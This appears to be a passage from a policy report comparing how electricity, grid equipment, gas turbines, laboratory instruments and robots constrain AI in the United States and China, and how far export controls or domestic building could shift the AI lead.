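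Off-grid solar looks much better than its electricity price suggests. The grid is nearly always cheaper if the cost of waiting for power is ignored. But when Newkirk and colleagues count lost computing time, solar panels and batteries that supply direct current all the way to the servers become the cheapest option in 85% of American locations. The share falls to about 55% if a gas plant can start in three years instead of four. The design needs no inverters, so the July restriction on foreign inverters hardly affects it, but it needs an enormous number of batteries.

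### Two countries short of different things

China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. The comparison below draws on several sources, including a Weijin Research analysis translated in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, from ruima's newsletter. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) gives China's official figure for 2025, and Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer* reports the US government's figure for planned additions in 2026. University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* compares how quickly a data centre can get power.

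| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2024 | 51 GW | 429 GW | ruima |
| Latest annual figure | 86 GW planned for 2026 | 543 GW added in 2025 | Energy Storage Wire; Energy Connects |
| Data centres' share of electricity demand in 2030 | Almost 7% | 2% | Energy Connects |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 9.1 cents, industrial average | Under 5.6 cents in subsidised hubs | ruima |
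| Time to connect | 2.5–5 years | Under a year for a 100-megawatt site, in principle | Newkirk and colleagues; University of Washington |

Capacity figures overstate how much electricity is available in both countries, because solar panels produce nothing at night and batteries only store power generated by other sources. About 99% of the planned American additions are solar, wind or batteries. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites projections that the peak load of American data centres will rise from 21–22 GW in 2024 to between 45 and 94 GW in 2030. One year of additions would cover even the highest projection in nominal capacity, but data centre developers need steady power at a particular place, delivered through equipment that they may not be able to buy.

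Connecting new power plants is especially slow in PJM, the regional grid that serves northern Virginia's cluster of data centres. The time from application to first commercial output rose from under two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years.

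China has far more spare electricity capacity. David Fishman, an analyst in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* says that data centres used 1.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and will use at most 4.6% in 2030. Coal plants, which generate more than half of China's electricity, run at 55% of capacity on average. Goldman Sachs expects China's spare capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the combined demand of the world's data centres.

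### What a power shortage does to the value of a chip

Chips and electricity combine in nearly fixed proportions, so the scarcer of the two sets a country's usable compute. Suppose the United States has 12 units of chips but only enough power to run 10, while China has 2 units of chips and enough power to run 20. An extra unit of chips adds no compute in the United States without more power, but taking one unit of chips from China halves its compute. The American power shortage therefore doesn't make chips any less valuable to China.

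Counting only chips that have power, the American lead in this example is fivefold rather than sixfold. If the United States sold its two idle units to China, no American server would lose power, but the lead would shrink from 5 to 2.5. A power shortage also makes it easier to meet the January rule's condition that H200 exports must not delay American orders, because American buyers without power for more chips will order fewer of them. In that case, the condition would not protect the lead. An American company could instead install the idle chips in an allied country with spare power.

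It is unclear how many chips sit idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company is shorter of power than of chips, and warned that chips without a powered building would sit unused. Elon Musk predicted in January that manufacturers would soon produce more chips than anyone outside China could turn on. Both men run companies that want faster approval for power projects. Nvidia still sold $68.1 billion of products in a quarter in which, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, "everybody is power limited". Customers would be unlikely to spend that much if they expected most of the chips to sit idle.

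Buyers who are short of power also have a good reason to replace old chips. If a new chip does twice as much computation per watt, a company can double its compute without a larger grid connection. The shortage therefore reduces the value of additional chips in America but can raise the value of more efficient ones.

A rich company can also get around a power shortage by paying more for electricity, while China has no comparable way to get around a chip shortage with money. In West Texas, the off-grid solar system that Newkirk and colleagues model supplies electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 18 cents above the American industrial average. That adds roughly 23 cents to each chip-hour, or a tenth of the $2.40 rental price. Few AI companies would leave a chip switched off to save that much. They would have to wait about two years for the system, though, and the electricity is much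 more expensive in cloudy places, reaching 61 cents per kilowatt-hour at a foggy site in northern California.

### Can cheap electricity make up for weaker chips?

In *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race*, published in the state-owned China Daily, Zheng (2026) presents abundant low-cost power as a counterweight to American chip controls. Zheng quotes Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, as saying that cheap power may provide "a critical workaround".

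Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses 1.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arithmetic operation, 2.3 times as much as the 0.81 used by Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The table shows Huawei's electricity cost per operation (energy multiplied by price) in China relative to Nvidia's in the United States. The Chinese price of 3 cents comes from Washington Post calculations cited by Zheng, and the U.S. price of 5.5 cents is for grid power in Houston.

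| Chinese price, cents per kWh | US price, cents per kWh | Huawei's electricity cost relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 9.1 | 1.42 |
| 3.0 | 9.1 | 0.76 |
| 5.6 | 5.5 | 2.35 |
| 3.0 | 5.5 | 1.26 |

So at average American prices, Huawei's system breaks even when Chinese power costs about 3.9 cents. Weijin Research uses the figures in the first row to claim that China spends "140% more" on electricity per operation, but the correct result is 42% more, or about 140% of the American cost. All these figures leave out cooling and assume that both systems run at full speed, which real workloads rarely achieve. The comparison also uses 2025 hardware. Huawei announced newer systems later that year without publishing their energy efficiency.

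At 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for an H100 costs about 12 cents an hour, or 5% of the rental price, so even free electricity would save little. A company choosing between two chips will care much more about their price and performance.

The argument is stronger when it is about the *quantity* of power. A country with electricity to spare can run inefficient chips on a scale that would overwhelm the American grid. Huawei's CloudMatrix already relies on inefficient chips, delivering about 1.7 times the computation of Nvidia's system for 3.9 times the energy. But it contains 384 chips where Nvidia's contains 72, so each Huawei chip does about a third as much work. To match Nvidia, China has to use about three times as many of the chips it is short of. Abundant electricity makes up for the wasted energy but doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. Memory has been an even tighter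 limit. CXMT's output of high-bandwidth memory in 2025 was enough for only about 250,000 of the Ascend 910C chips that CloudMatrix uses.

China has also wasted some of the compute it has. Its 2022 national plan, "East Data, West Compute", directs data centres to western regions such as Inner Mongolia and Gansu, where power is cheap. Data centres there are better suited to model training, which tolerates a slow connection, than to services that must answer users in the east within a fraction of a second. MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese media, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Many of those centres had the wrong chips or the wrong location for the work customers wanted.

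That figure is old, and demand for AI has grown enormously since. Such idle capacity still weakens the chip controls a little, because China can respond to a cut in supply by using badly placed chips more fully, much as Germany used its spare ball bearings. It also means that counting China's chips overstates its usable compute. More power stations in Gansu would not help with either problem.

### Who could withhold transformers

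The United States and its allies could not do much damage to China by refusing to sell it transformers, even if there were no smuggling or retaliation. China has about 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity and exported 60 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) worth in 2025, according to the China Electricity Council. American manufacturers can't fill their domestic orders.

China is better placed to hurt the United States by restricting power equipment than the reverse. It supplies more than half of American imports of low-voltage transformers and of grid batteries, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) says Chinese manufacturers make 70–90% of some essential grid components. American utilities have mostly avoided Chinese transformers for years, but data centres buy them because Chinese factories deliver sooner. Wood Mackenzie says data centres have turned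 to China especially for units above 100 megavolt-amperes, where the shortage is worst. One unit of that size can carry roughly the load of 75,000 H100s, so a few dozen late deliveries could delay the use of a very large number of chips.

Yet the move to restrict this trade came from Washington. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order of 26 August, covers substation transformers, turbines, circuit breakers, grid batteries, backup generators and some UPS systems. It forbids new purchases when the Energy Secretary finds both a link to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or a cut in supply. The order may apply to 24 countries, but Wood Mackenzie expects China to account for nearly all the affected trade.

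Like the robot ban, the order restricts imports and takes nothing away from China's own grid. Officials fear that foreign equipment contains hidden remote access, and that a supplier could stop deliveries in a crisis. These concerns are serious, since Chinese state hackers have already broken into American power systems. But the order itself cuts off some of the supply that officials fear losing. It also allows the Energy Secretary to require the replacement of existing equipment, which would add buyers to the queue, although the Secretary must first consider whether secure replacements are available.

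The order's effect depends heavily on the detailed rules, which the Energy Department has until 24 December to publish, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The order excludes local distribution, so many of the low-voltage transformers that China supplies probably fall outside it. It isn't yet clear how far the order applies to equipment that serves only a data centre. The Secretary can approve suppliers in advance.

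If Beijing cut off the remaining trade, AI companies might not suffer most. Each month of delay would cost them so much that they would outbid nearly everyone else for transformers from other countries. Yury Dvorkin expects deliveries to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". Small-town utilities would rarely be the highest bidders, so the damage would show up as higher electricity bills and slower grid repairs. Data centres would still suffer some of the damage, because they depend on utilities to build the substations and lines that serve them.

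Yao and Dvorkin's model gives a rough idea of the effect. If the United States lost up to 70% of the materials it gets from unstable trading partners, the transformer shortage in 2030 would grow from almost 15% to about 25%. That would be painful, but much less severe than China losing its imports of advanced chipmaking equipment. Chinese denial would also weaken over time, because manufacturers elsewhere are expanding their factories.

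### Heavy gas turbines

Large gas turbines look like the best target for export controls in the power sector. GE Vernova, Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market, and South Korea's Doosan is growing quickly. All four are based in the United States or allied countries. The turbines' hottest blades work in gas above the melting point of their metal, so making them takes special alloys, internal cooling channels and decades of practice. Chinese companies make smaller turbines but have found the largest and most efficient ones hard to copy.

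Enforcement would also be fairly easy, because a heavy turbine weighs hundreds of tonnes and needs regular servicing, often by its manufacturer. Servicing accounts for $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion order book across all its businesses. Governments could therefore degrade turbines already in China by stopping maintenance and spare parts, as they could with lithography machines. Manufacturers would lose little from a ban on new sales, because American customers are waiting for the same machines.

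China, however, hardly needs gas turbines. Gas generated only 2% of its electricity in 2024, compared with 55% from coal and 36% from hydro, solar, nuclear and wind. A ban on new turbines would leave the existing gas plants running. If servicing stopped and every gas plant eventually failed, China could replace their annual output by running its coal plants at 57% of capacity instead of 55%. Some cities would have trouble meeting peak demand, because gas plants can start quickly, but batteries can do the same job and China is the world's leading producer of them.

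Gas turbines meet the criteria of supply, replacement, enforcement and cost at least moderately well, but they fail the criterion of need. An export ban might let a few American data centres get their turbines earlier, which would probably help the United States more than losing the turbines would hurt China.

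## Laboratory automation and scientific instruments

AI models can design experiments much faster than laboratories can carry them out. Designing an experiment takes very little compute, so even a country with few chips can design more experiments than it can run. Laboratory science is therefore one of the areas where restricting a rival's access to chips is likely to achieve least.

Since January 2025, the US Commerce Department has required licences to export two kinds of biological laboratory instrument, partly because they produce data for training AI models. Of all export controls, this one comes closest to restricting a complement to AI other than computing.

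### A hundred times the proposals, twice the experiments

Suppose a laboratory's chemists propose 100 compounds a month and test them all, and one in a hundred works. An AI model then raises the number of proposals to 10,000 a month, while new robots double testing capacity to 200. If the chemists test 200 of these compounds at random, they find two that work each month instead of one.

The model can also help the chemists choose which compounds to test. If one in twenty of its top 200 proposals works, they find ten working compounds a month. Finding ten by testing at random would take 1,000 tests. With perfect predictions, the top 200 would include all 100 working compounds, and testing would hardly limit the laboratory. Predictions in biology are far from perfect, partly because models have to learn from the results of earlier experiments.

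The CES formula used earlier gives a result between these cases. With sigma at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in AI labour and a doubling of laboratory capacity raise output 3.9 times. Halving AI labour would then reduce output by only 2%, while halving laboratory capacity would reduce it by half.

A case study in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) shows that AI can make some experiments unnecessary while creating a need for others. Immunologists gave GPT-5 Pro their data on T cells, and it suggested controls that they thought could spare them many months of unnecessary testing. It also proposed several new experiments that they would have to perform before publishing.

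### Inside an automated laboratory

Most automated biology takes place on plastic plates with 96 or 384 small wells, each holding a separate experiment. The table shows the main equipment. Its last column is a rough ranking based on which companies compete in China, not on measured import shares.

| Equipment | What it does | Leading suppliers | China's dependence on imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handlers | Dispense tiny volumes into wells | Hamilton, Tecan and Beckman Coulter, from the United States and Switzerland | Moderate, and lower for simple machines |
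| DNA sequencers | Read genetic code | Illumina (United States), MGI (China) | Low |
| Mass spectrometers | Identify molecules by their mass | Thermo Fisher, Agilent, Waters, SCIEX and Bruker (United States), Shimadzu (Japan) | High for research models |
| Flow cytometers | Measure cells one at a time | BD, Beckman Coulter and Cytek (United States), Sony (Japan) | High for the best models, but falling |
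| Robotic arms | Carry plates between instruments | Japanese, European and Chinese companies | Low |
| Scheduling software | Assigns plates to instruments | American specialists, or the laboratory's own programmers | Low |

Sequencers show how quickly a chokepoint can disappear. Illumina once dominated the market, but in March 2025 Beijing banned the company from selling new sequencers in China, in retaliation for American tariffs. Beijing probably would not have done so if China had no domestic supplier.

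A laboratory that owns the equipment still needs someone to make it work together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a laboratory may be highly integrated but limited to a narrow range of movements, or dexterous but hard to connect to an AI agent. A language model makes such a laboratory easier to instruct, but engineers still have to solve the same mechanical problems.

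### GPT-5 in a Boston laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a procedure in which GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures and software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then filled the plates, incubated them for about 20 hours and measured how brightly a fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch.

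The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in six rounds over six months, or about 160 mixtures a day. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher project totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. The best recipe produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from GPT-5. Costs fell and yields jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the record-holders' paper. But Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the DNA template and the cell extract. The $698 figure comes from the earlier team's published results, not from a side-by-side test. OpenAI acknowledges that the project covered only one protein and one production system.

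The project also ran into several physical limits. In the first round, results from identical mixtures varied by more than 40% until staff reformulated some ingredients. The team could not buy most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested. Incubation times could drift from the planned 20 hours when the laboratory was busy. Staff still had to prepare, load and unload the materials. OpenAI says the cost of reagents becomes the limiting factor at this scale.

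### The January 2025 rule

*Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. The rule covers flow cytometers, certain mass spectrometers and the know-how to develop or produce them.

A flow cytometer passes cells through laser beams and measures the light from dyes attached to them. The rule applies to cytometers and cell sorters with at least 26 detectors or channels, and to those specially designed for spectral analysis, which records the full range of colours each dye emits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) says such machines let scientists rapidly produce large biological datasets.

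The mass spectrometers use liquid chromatography to separate a mixture before weighing its molecules. The rule covers only those specially designed for top-down proteomics, the study of whole proteins rather than the fragments chemists usually cut them into.

According to the rule, these instruments produce high-quality data suitable for developing AI and biological design tools, and BIS was worried that "countries of concern" could use such data to train AI for military purposes. The rule's examples are human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials and possibly biological weapons. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, likewise presented the rule as a limit on tools for training AI.

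Applications to export to China face a presumption of denial, so officials will normally refuse them. The rule names Macau but covers mainland China through its membership of two country groups, D:1 and D:5. Exporters need no licence to ship to a group of mostly allied countries and can use licence exceptions for many others. BIS judges licence applications case by case unless the presumption of denial applies. Instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised as medical devices are exempt.

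BIS expected about 1,170 more licence applications a year and estimated that they would take 580 hours of paperwork. That estimate leaves out lost sales, the main cost to manufacturers.

The rule has outlasted the change of administration. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) wrote that most of Biden's last-minute controls appeared to be unaffected by President Trump's freeze on new regulations. On 12 August 2026, the government's online edition of *The Commerce Control List* (eCFR) still included both instruments, with the same technical definitions.

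#### The industry's objections

The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies, asked BIS to suspend the rule. In *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), it said, without naming any companies, that one Chinese firm was advertising a spectral cytometer with 64 channels and another a model with 38. Both are well above the rule's threshold of 26. It added that competitors make mass spectrometers in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union, outside the reach of the licence requirement.

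The Council is lobbying for its members, and a machine's channel count is a poor guide to its accuracy or reliability. But the Council's objection is serious because the United States acted alone. If a German or Japanese company can make the sale instead, the rule takes a customer from an American company without denying China the instrument.

In the Council's member survey, 43% of companies said US export controls had affected them. Of those, 48% had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 30% to other foreign ones. These figures cover every kind of export control, so they don't show the effect of the instrument rule alone.

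### The Genesis Mission and its Chinese equivalents

The US government is also trying to increase its own laboratory capacity. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing. The programme had selected 297 projects by the end of its first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026).

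Separately, the department's Office of Science chose four national laboratories in October 2026 to lead robotics projects. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes them:

- Argonne's MAESTRO will test whether laboratory robots can improve with experience and use their skills on new instruments.
- Brookhaven's DART will study how robots fail, and whether an experiment produced valid results as well as whether the robot completed its movements.
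- Oak Ridge's TRACE will develop standard connections, so that a laboratory can adopt another's automation without rebuilding all the software.
- SLAC's SPIRE will automate work at X-ray and electron-beam facilities, where some decisions take microseconds and others take hours.

These projects will mainly produce methods and software, so they won't double the number of experiments America can run any time soon. Because much of the software will be open, Chinese laboratories could probably use it too.

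Some of the money may also come from other research. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, says Darío Gil, who heads the programme, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If the reports are right, some of the new capacity will come at the expense of existing laboratories.

China has similar ambitions. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 lists science first among its fields and calls for upgrading research facilities with AI. In 2023 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China described a robotic chemist that made catalysts from Martian meteorites, and the Shenzhen company XtalPi uses robots for drug chemistry. These examples show that Chinese engineers can build automated laboratories, but they don't show how many of the instruments inside are Chinese.

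### Should governments restrict more instruments?

Of the five tests for a controllable input, laboratory instruments do best on need. A country with many more ideas than it can test would lose a lot if its laboratories shrank. But a ban on new instruments would leave existing ones running. If they last ten years, even a complete ban with no substitutes would shrink the stock by only about a tenth a year. Animal studies and clinical trials can also delay a new drug for years, however many instruments a country has.

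The current rule restricts a narrow part of laboratory capacity. GPT-5's protein project relied on liquid dispensers, incubators and fluorescence readers, none of which the rule covers. To slow that kind of work, governments would have to restrict basic equipment that thousands of ordinary laboratories use and that Chinese companies can increasingly make.

High-end mass spectrometers are the best candidates for export controls, judged by how concentrated their supply is and how hard they are to replace. A few companies in the United States, Europe and Japan make most of them, and matching their precision takes years. Those governments could do much more damage together than the United States could alone. They could also withhold servicing and spare parts for instruments already in China, as governments could with lithography machines. Cytometers look less promising if the Chinese models work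 as advertised.

Enforcement would be difficult even with full cooperation. Only a few factories can use an EUV machine, but hospitals, universities and drug companies all over the world buy cytometers and mass spectrometers, and many later sell them second-hand. A dealer in a third country could resell one to a Chinese buyer.

Chinese companies could also pay a contract laboratory abroad to run the experiments and send back the results, much as they rented chips in foreign data centres. This would be awkward for fresh human cells, which don't travel well, but easier for stable protein samples. This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to limit training data, because a laboratory has to collect a dataset only once, and anyone with a copy can then train a model on it.

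Patients would bear some of the harm from these controls. The Council says these instruments are used overwhelmingly for civilian purposes, such as cancer research and drug development, and asked for a licence exemption for hospitals and medical researchers. The existing exemption for authorised medical devices protects some diagnosis but not most research. Slowing Chinese medical research would also do some harm in the United States, because American patients could benefit from a cancer drug discovered in China. A chip ban slows medical research too, but it also restricts many military and commercial uses of AI.

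The US and China are already extending their restrictions in biotechnology. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed limits on American investment in certain Chinese biotechnology activities, with comments due by 7 December. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Curbs on China Investments Put Biotech Innovation at Risk* (2026) notes that the draft puts biotechnology alongside semiconductors and AI. China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to respond, according to EconoTimes' *China Opposes U.S. Plan That Would Add Biotech to Investment Controls* (2026). China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that China has also proposed export controls on some of its biopharmaceutical technology. Western drug companies buy a great deal of laboratory work from Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec, so China could retaliate against an instrument ban by restricting those services.

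A narrow control may still be worthwhile if it keeps specialised instruments out of military laboratories. But it would probably do little to slow China's AI-driven science in general, because the instruments easiest to withhold are a small share of those Chinese laboratories use.

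## Easing one's own shortages instead of denying a rival

A government that can't stop a rival from buying laboratory robots can still buy more for its own laboratories. If its lead is the ratio of its output to the rival's, it can widen that lead by raising its own output as well as by lowering the rival's.

### What each policy does to the lead

In the earlier example, one country is rich in chips (C = 10, K = 1) and the other is poor in them (C = 1, K = 10). The table shows what the chip-rich country can achieve when sigma is 0.5.

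| What the chip-rich country does | Its output | Rival's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Doubles its own chips | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| Doubles its own complements | 3.33 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Halves the rival's complements | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| Halves the rival's chips | 1.82 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| Doubles its own complements and halves the rival's chips | 3.33 | 0.95 | 3.50 |

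A country that doubles its own complements widens its lead almost as much as it would by halving the rival's chips. Doubling complements also makes the country 83% richer, while denying the rival chips doesn't make it any richer. The gain from building would be the same even if the rival made everything it needed and an embargo couldn't work.

The effects of the two policies multiply, so a government has to choose between them only if one interferes with the other. A weakness of building is that the rival can build too. If the chip-poor country doubled its chips in the meantime, which governments impose chip controls to prevent, its output would also reach 3.33 and the lead would vanish.

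The case for adding complements depends on sigma, which measures how easily chips and complements substitute for each other. At a sigma of 0.5, 1% more complements raises the chip-rich country's output by 0.91%, while 1% more chips raises it by 0.09%. At a sigma of 1 the two gains are equal, and at 2 the gain from chips is three times as large. So anyone who thinks scarce robots and laboratories weaken the case for chip controls should also think that America would gain a lot from more robots and laboratories.

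Electricity works differently because it counts as part of C. If new power supplies let the chip-rich country run 12 units of chips instead of 10, its factories produce only 1.5% more, since they are still short of robots. The extra compute is worth more in software and AI research. A government should therefore ease its robot shortage first if it mainly wants automated factories, and its shortage of electrical transformers if it wants to stay ahead in AI research.

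### What denial costs the country that imposes it

Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit in 2025 after the Trump administration extended export controls to the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier rules. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a critique from the think tank ITIF, warns that the American market is too small to fund chip companies' next generation of products without foreign revenue. That danger looks remote while demand is so strong. The $5.5 billion is about 8% of what Nvidia later sold in a single quarter.

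Companies also give up sales that the rules allow. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, American suppliers often drop other Chinese customers when Washington restricts one, and avoid new ones for fear that they will pass on the technology. The suppliers did not make up for the lost sales with customers outside China. Seth's *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds* reports a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council in which nearly half of 175 respondents said American controls and sanctions had affected them. The Council's members want to sell to China, so the survey probably overstates the harm to American business as a whole.

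Some of the lost sales go to other foreign suppliers. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) draws on a European Commission study to argue that the controls mostly redirected American profits to other countries. US chip exports to China fell by 22–36%, and China's share of the global semiconductor industry grew by 18% between 2017 and 2023. But most of that period preceded the October 2022 controls, and China's share of the whole industry is weak evidence about the advanced chips that the controls cover.

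Export controls leak less when allies take part. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model by the economists Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão in which coordinated controls reduce the target's imports of controlled goods substantially more than American controls alone do.

Staying in the Chinese market can also cost American companies sales later, because they may be training the firms that will compete with them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives the example of Tesla, which helped build a Chinese supply chain that now serves its competitors. Most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for those competitors now.

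Enforcing export controls takes officials' time and invites lobbying. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A company with billions of dollars at stake has as much reason to lobby over an export rule as over a subsidy, though economists usually treat capture by industry as a risk of subsidies.

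Retaliation could do more damage than all of this. *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes how China suspended rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 after ships collided near disputed islands. The commission warns that such dependence takes years to unwind. In the illustrative example, if the rival responds to losing half its chips by halving the chip-rich country's complements, both countries end up producing 0.95, which erases the lead and leaves both poorer. A real magnet embargo would be slower and milder, because it would stop new robots from being built without disabling old ones.

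### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reports Morgan Stanley data, first published by the South China Morning Post, on 229 companies that joined the STAR Market, Shanghai's stock exchange board for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings targeted a technology for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Morgan Stanley identified 21 such companies, 19 of them closely tied to semiconductors.

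These figures show where investors are putting money, so they are weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Companies usually list to pay for work they haven't finished. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) reports that InnoGrit, which designs storage controller chips, planned to spend its proceeds on two projects to bring data centre and AI storage products to market. Beijing also influences which companies list. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) describes a government push to support listings by chip and AI firms, and reports that technology companies had raised $3.1 billion by late June.

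Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the quarter ending in October, which is hard to reconcile with TechRadar's suggestion that China may no longer need American hardware.

China's drive for self-reliance also began long before the 2022 controls. By ITIF's figures, its national chip funds raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $95 billion altogether. Estimates of total support vary widely. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* puts it at well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. Spread over those 17 years, $150 billion is about $9 billion a year. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $53 billion, so the article is wrong to equate China's support with a US CHIPS Act virtually every year.

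Still, controls have probably strengthened China's drive to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that American limits on processors in the early 2000s inspired China to try harder. More recently, CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers have switched to domestic suppliers, partly as a hedge against new restrictions. The same article cites a projection that domestic companies will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share can rise without any increase in Chinese production, though, because a ban removes imports from the total.

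Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much export controls would have to increase China's self-reliance to backfire. The scenarios compare compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with remote access through American cloud companies | 5x | 3x |
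| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 17x | 5x |

For any given growth in Chinese production, strict controls leave the larger gap. Critics fear that strict controls cause fast growth that looser ones would have prevented. If so, the gap is fivefold under either policy, and strict controls would make Washington give up the revenue and its hold over the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise have rented, without widening the gap. But this argument depends on the controls accounting for the whole difference between slow and fast growth, which seems unlikely given that Beijing has been funding the industry since 2014.

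### American measures at home

On 20 April 2026 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to expand supplies of grid equipment (White House, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Section 303 lets the government pay for new production capacity, for instance by promising to buy what a factory makes. That spring, the Energy Department had not yet named any projects or funding, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*.

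A month earlier, an executive order had given the department power over the allocation of energy contracts under another part of the law, according to FAS's *Trump’s DPA Play*. In a shortage, that power is less useful than money for a new factory, which eventually shortens the queue. Moving a data centre's transformer to the front makes another buyer wait longer.

Faster permits do not require new factories. Goujon and colleagues call energy supply and transmission the core binding constraints on data centres outside China, and list faster permits and grid connections among the most urgent remedies. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and their power supplies. However, states, local authorities and grid operators make many of the decisions that delay projects, and Rhodium Group notes a growing public backlash against new data centres.

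The administration's main initiative on factory robots, a Section 232 investigation that the Commerce Department opened on 2 September 2025, has so far led to trade talks but no tariffs. Trump allowed 180 days for the talks, until 26 April 2027. If they fail, he could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or create incentives for production in the United States.

American factories installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, 12% more than the year before, while Chinese installations rose by 20%, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026) and a related headline. So America added robots faster than before but fell further behind China. The government has put forward more money for laboratories, through the $5 billion Genesis Mission.

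### Protecting the maker and charging the user

A tariff on robots helps American robot makers by raising the price that other American manufacturers pay for robots. Those other manufacturers are a much larger group. According to the October proclamation, the United States produced about $86 billion of the equipment in 2024, compared with $7.1 trillion of total manufactured goods.

Suppose the chip-rich country has a fixed budget for complements and a tariff raises their prices by 15%. It can then buy 13% fewer, and output falls by 12%. The same price increase on chips would reduce output by only about 1%. The example overstates the immediate damage, since a tariff affects new purchases but not machines already in use, but it shows why a country should be most careful about taxing the input it is short of.

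Robotics makes the conflict worse because the investigation also covers the machines that make robot parts. These include machining centres, grinding equipment and industrial presses, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. American output would have to grow by 63–83% to replace those imports. Sun found no confirmed American builder that makes grinders for small gears in volume. A tariff on those grinders would therefore protect almost nobody at first, and would raise the cost of starting to produce robot gears in America.

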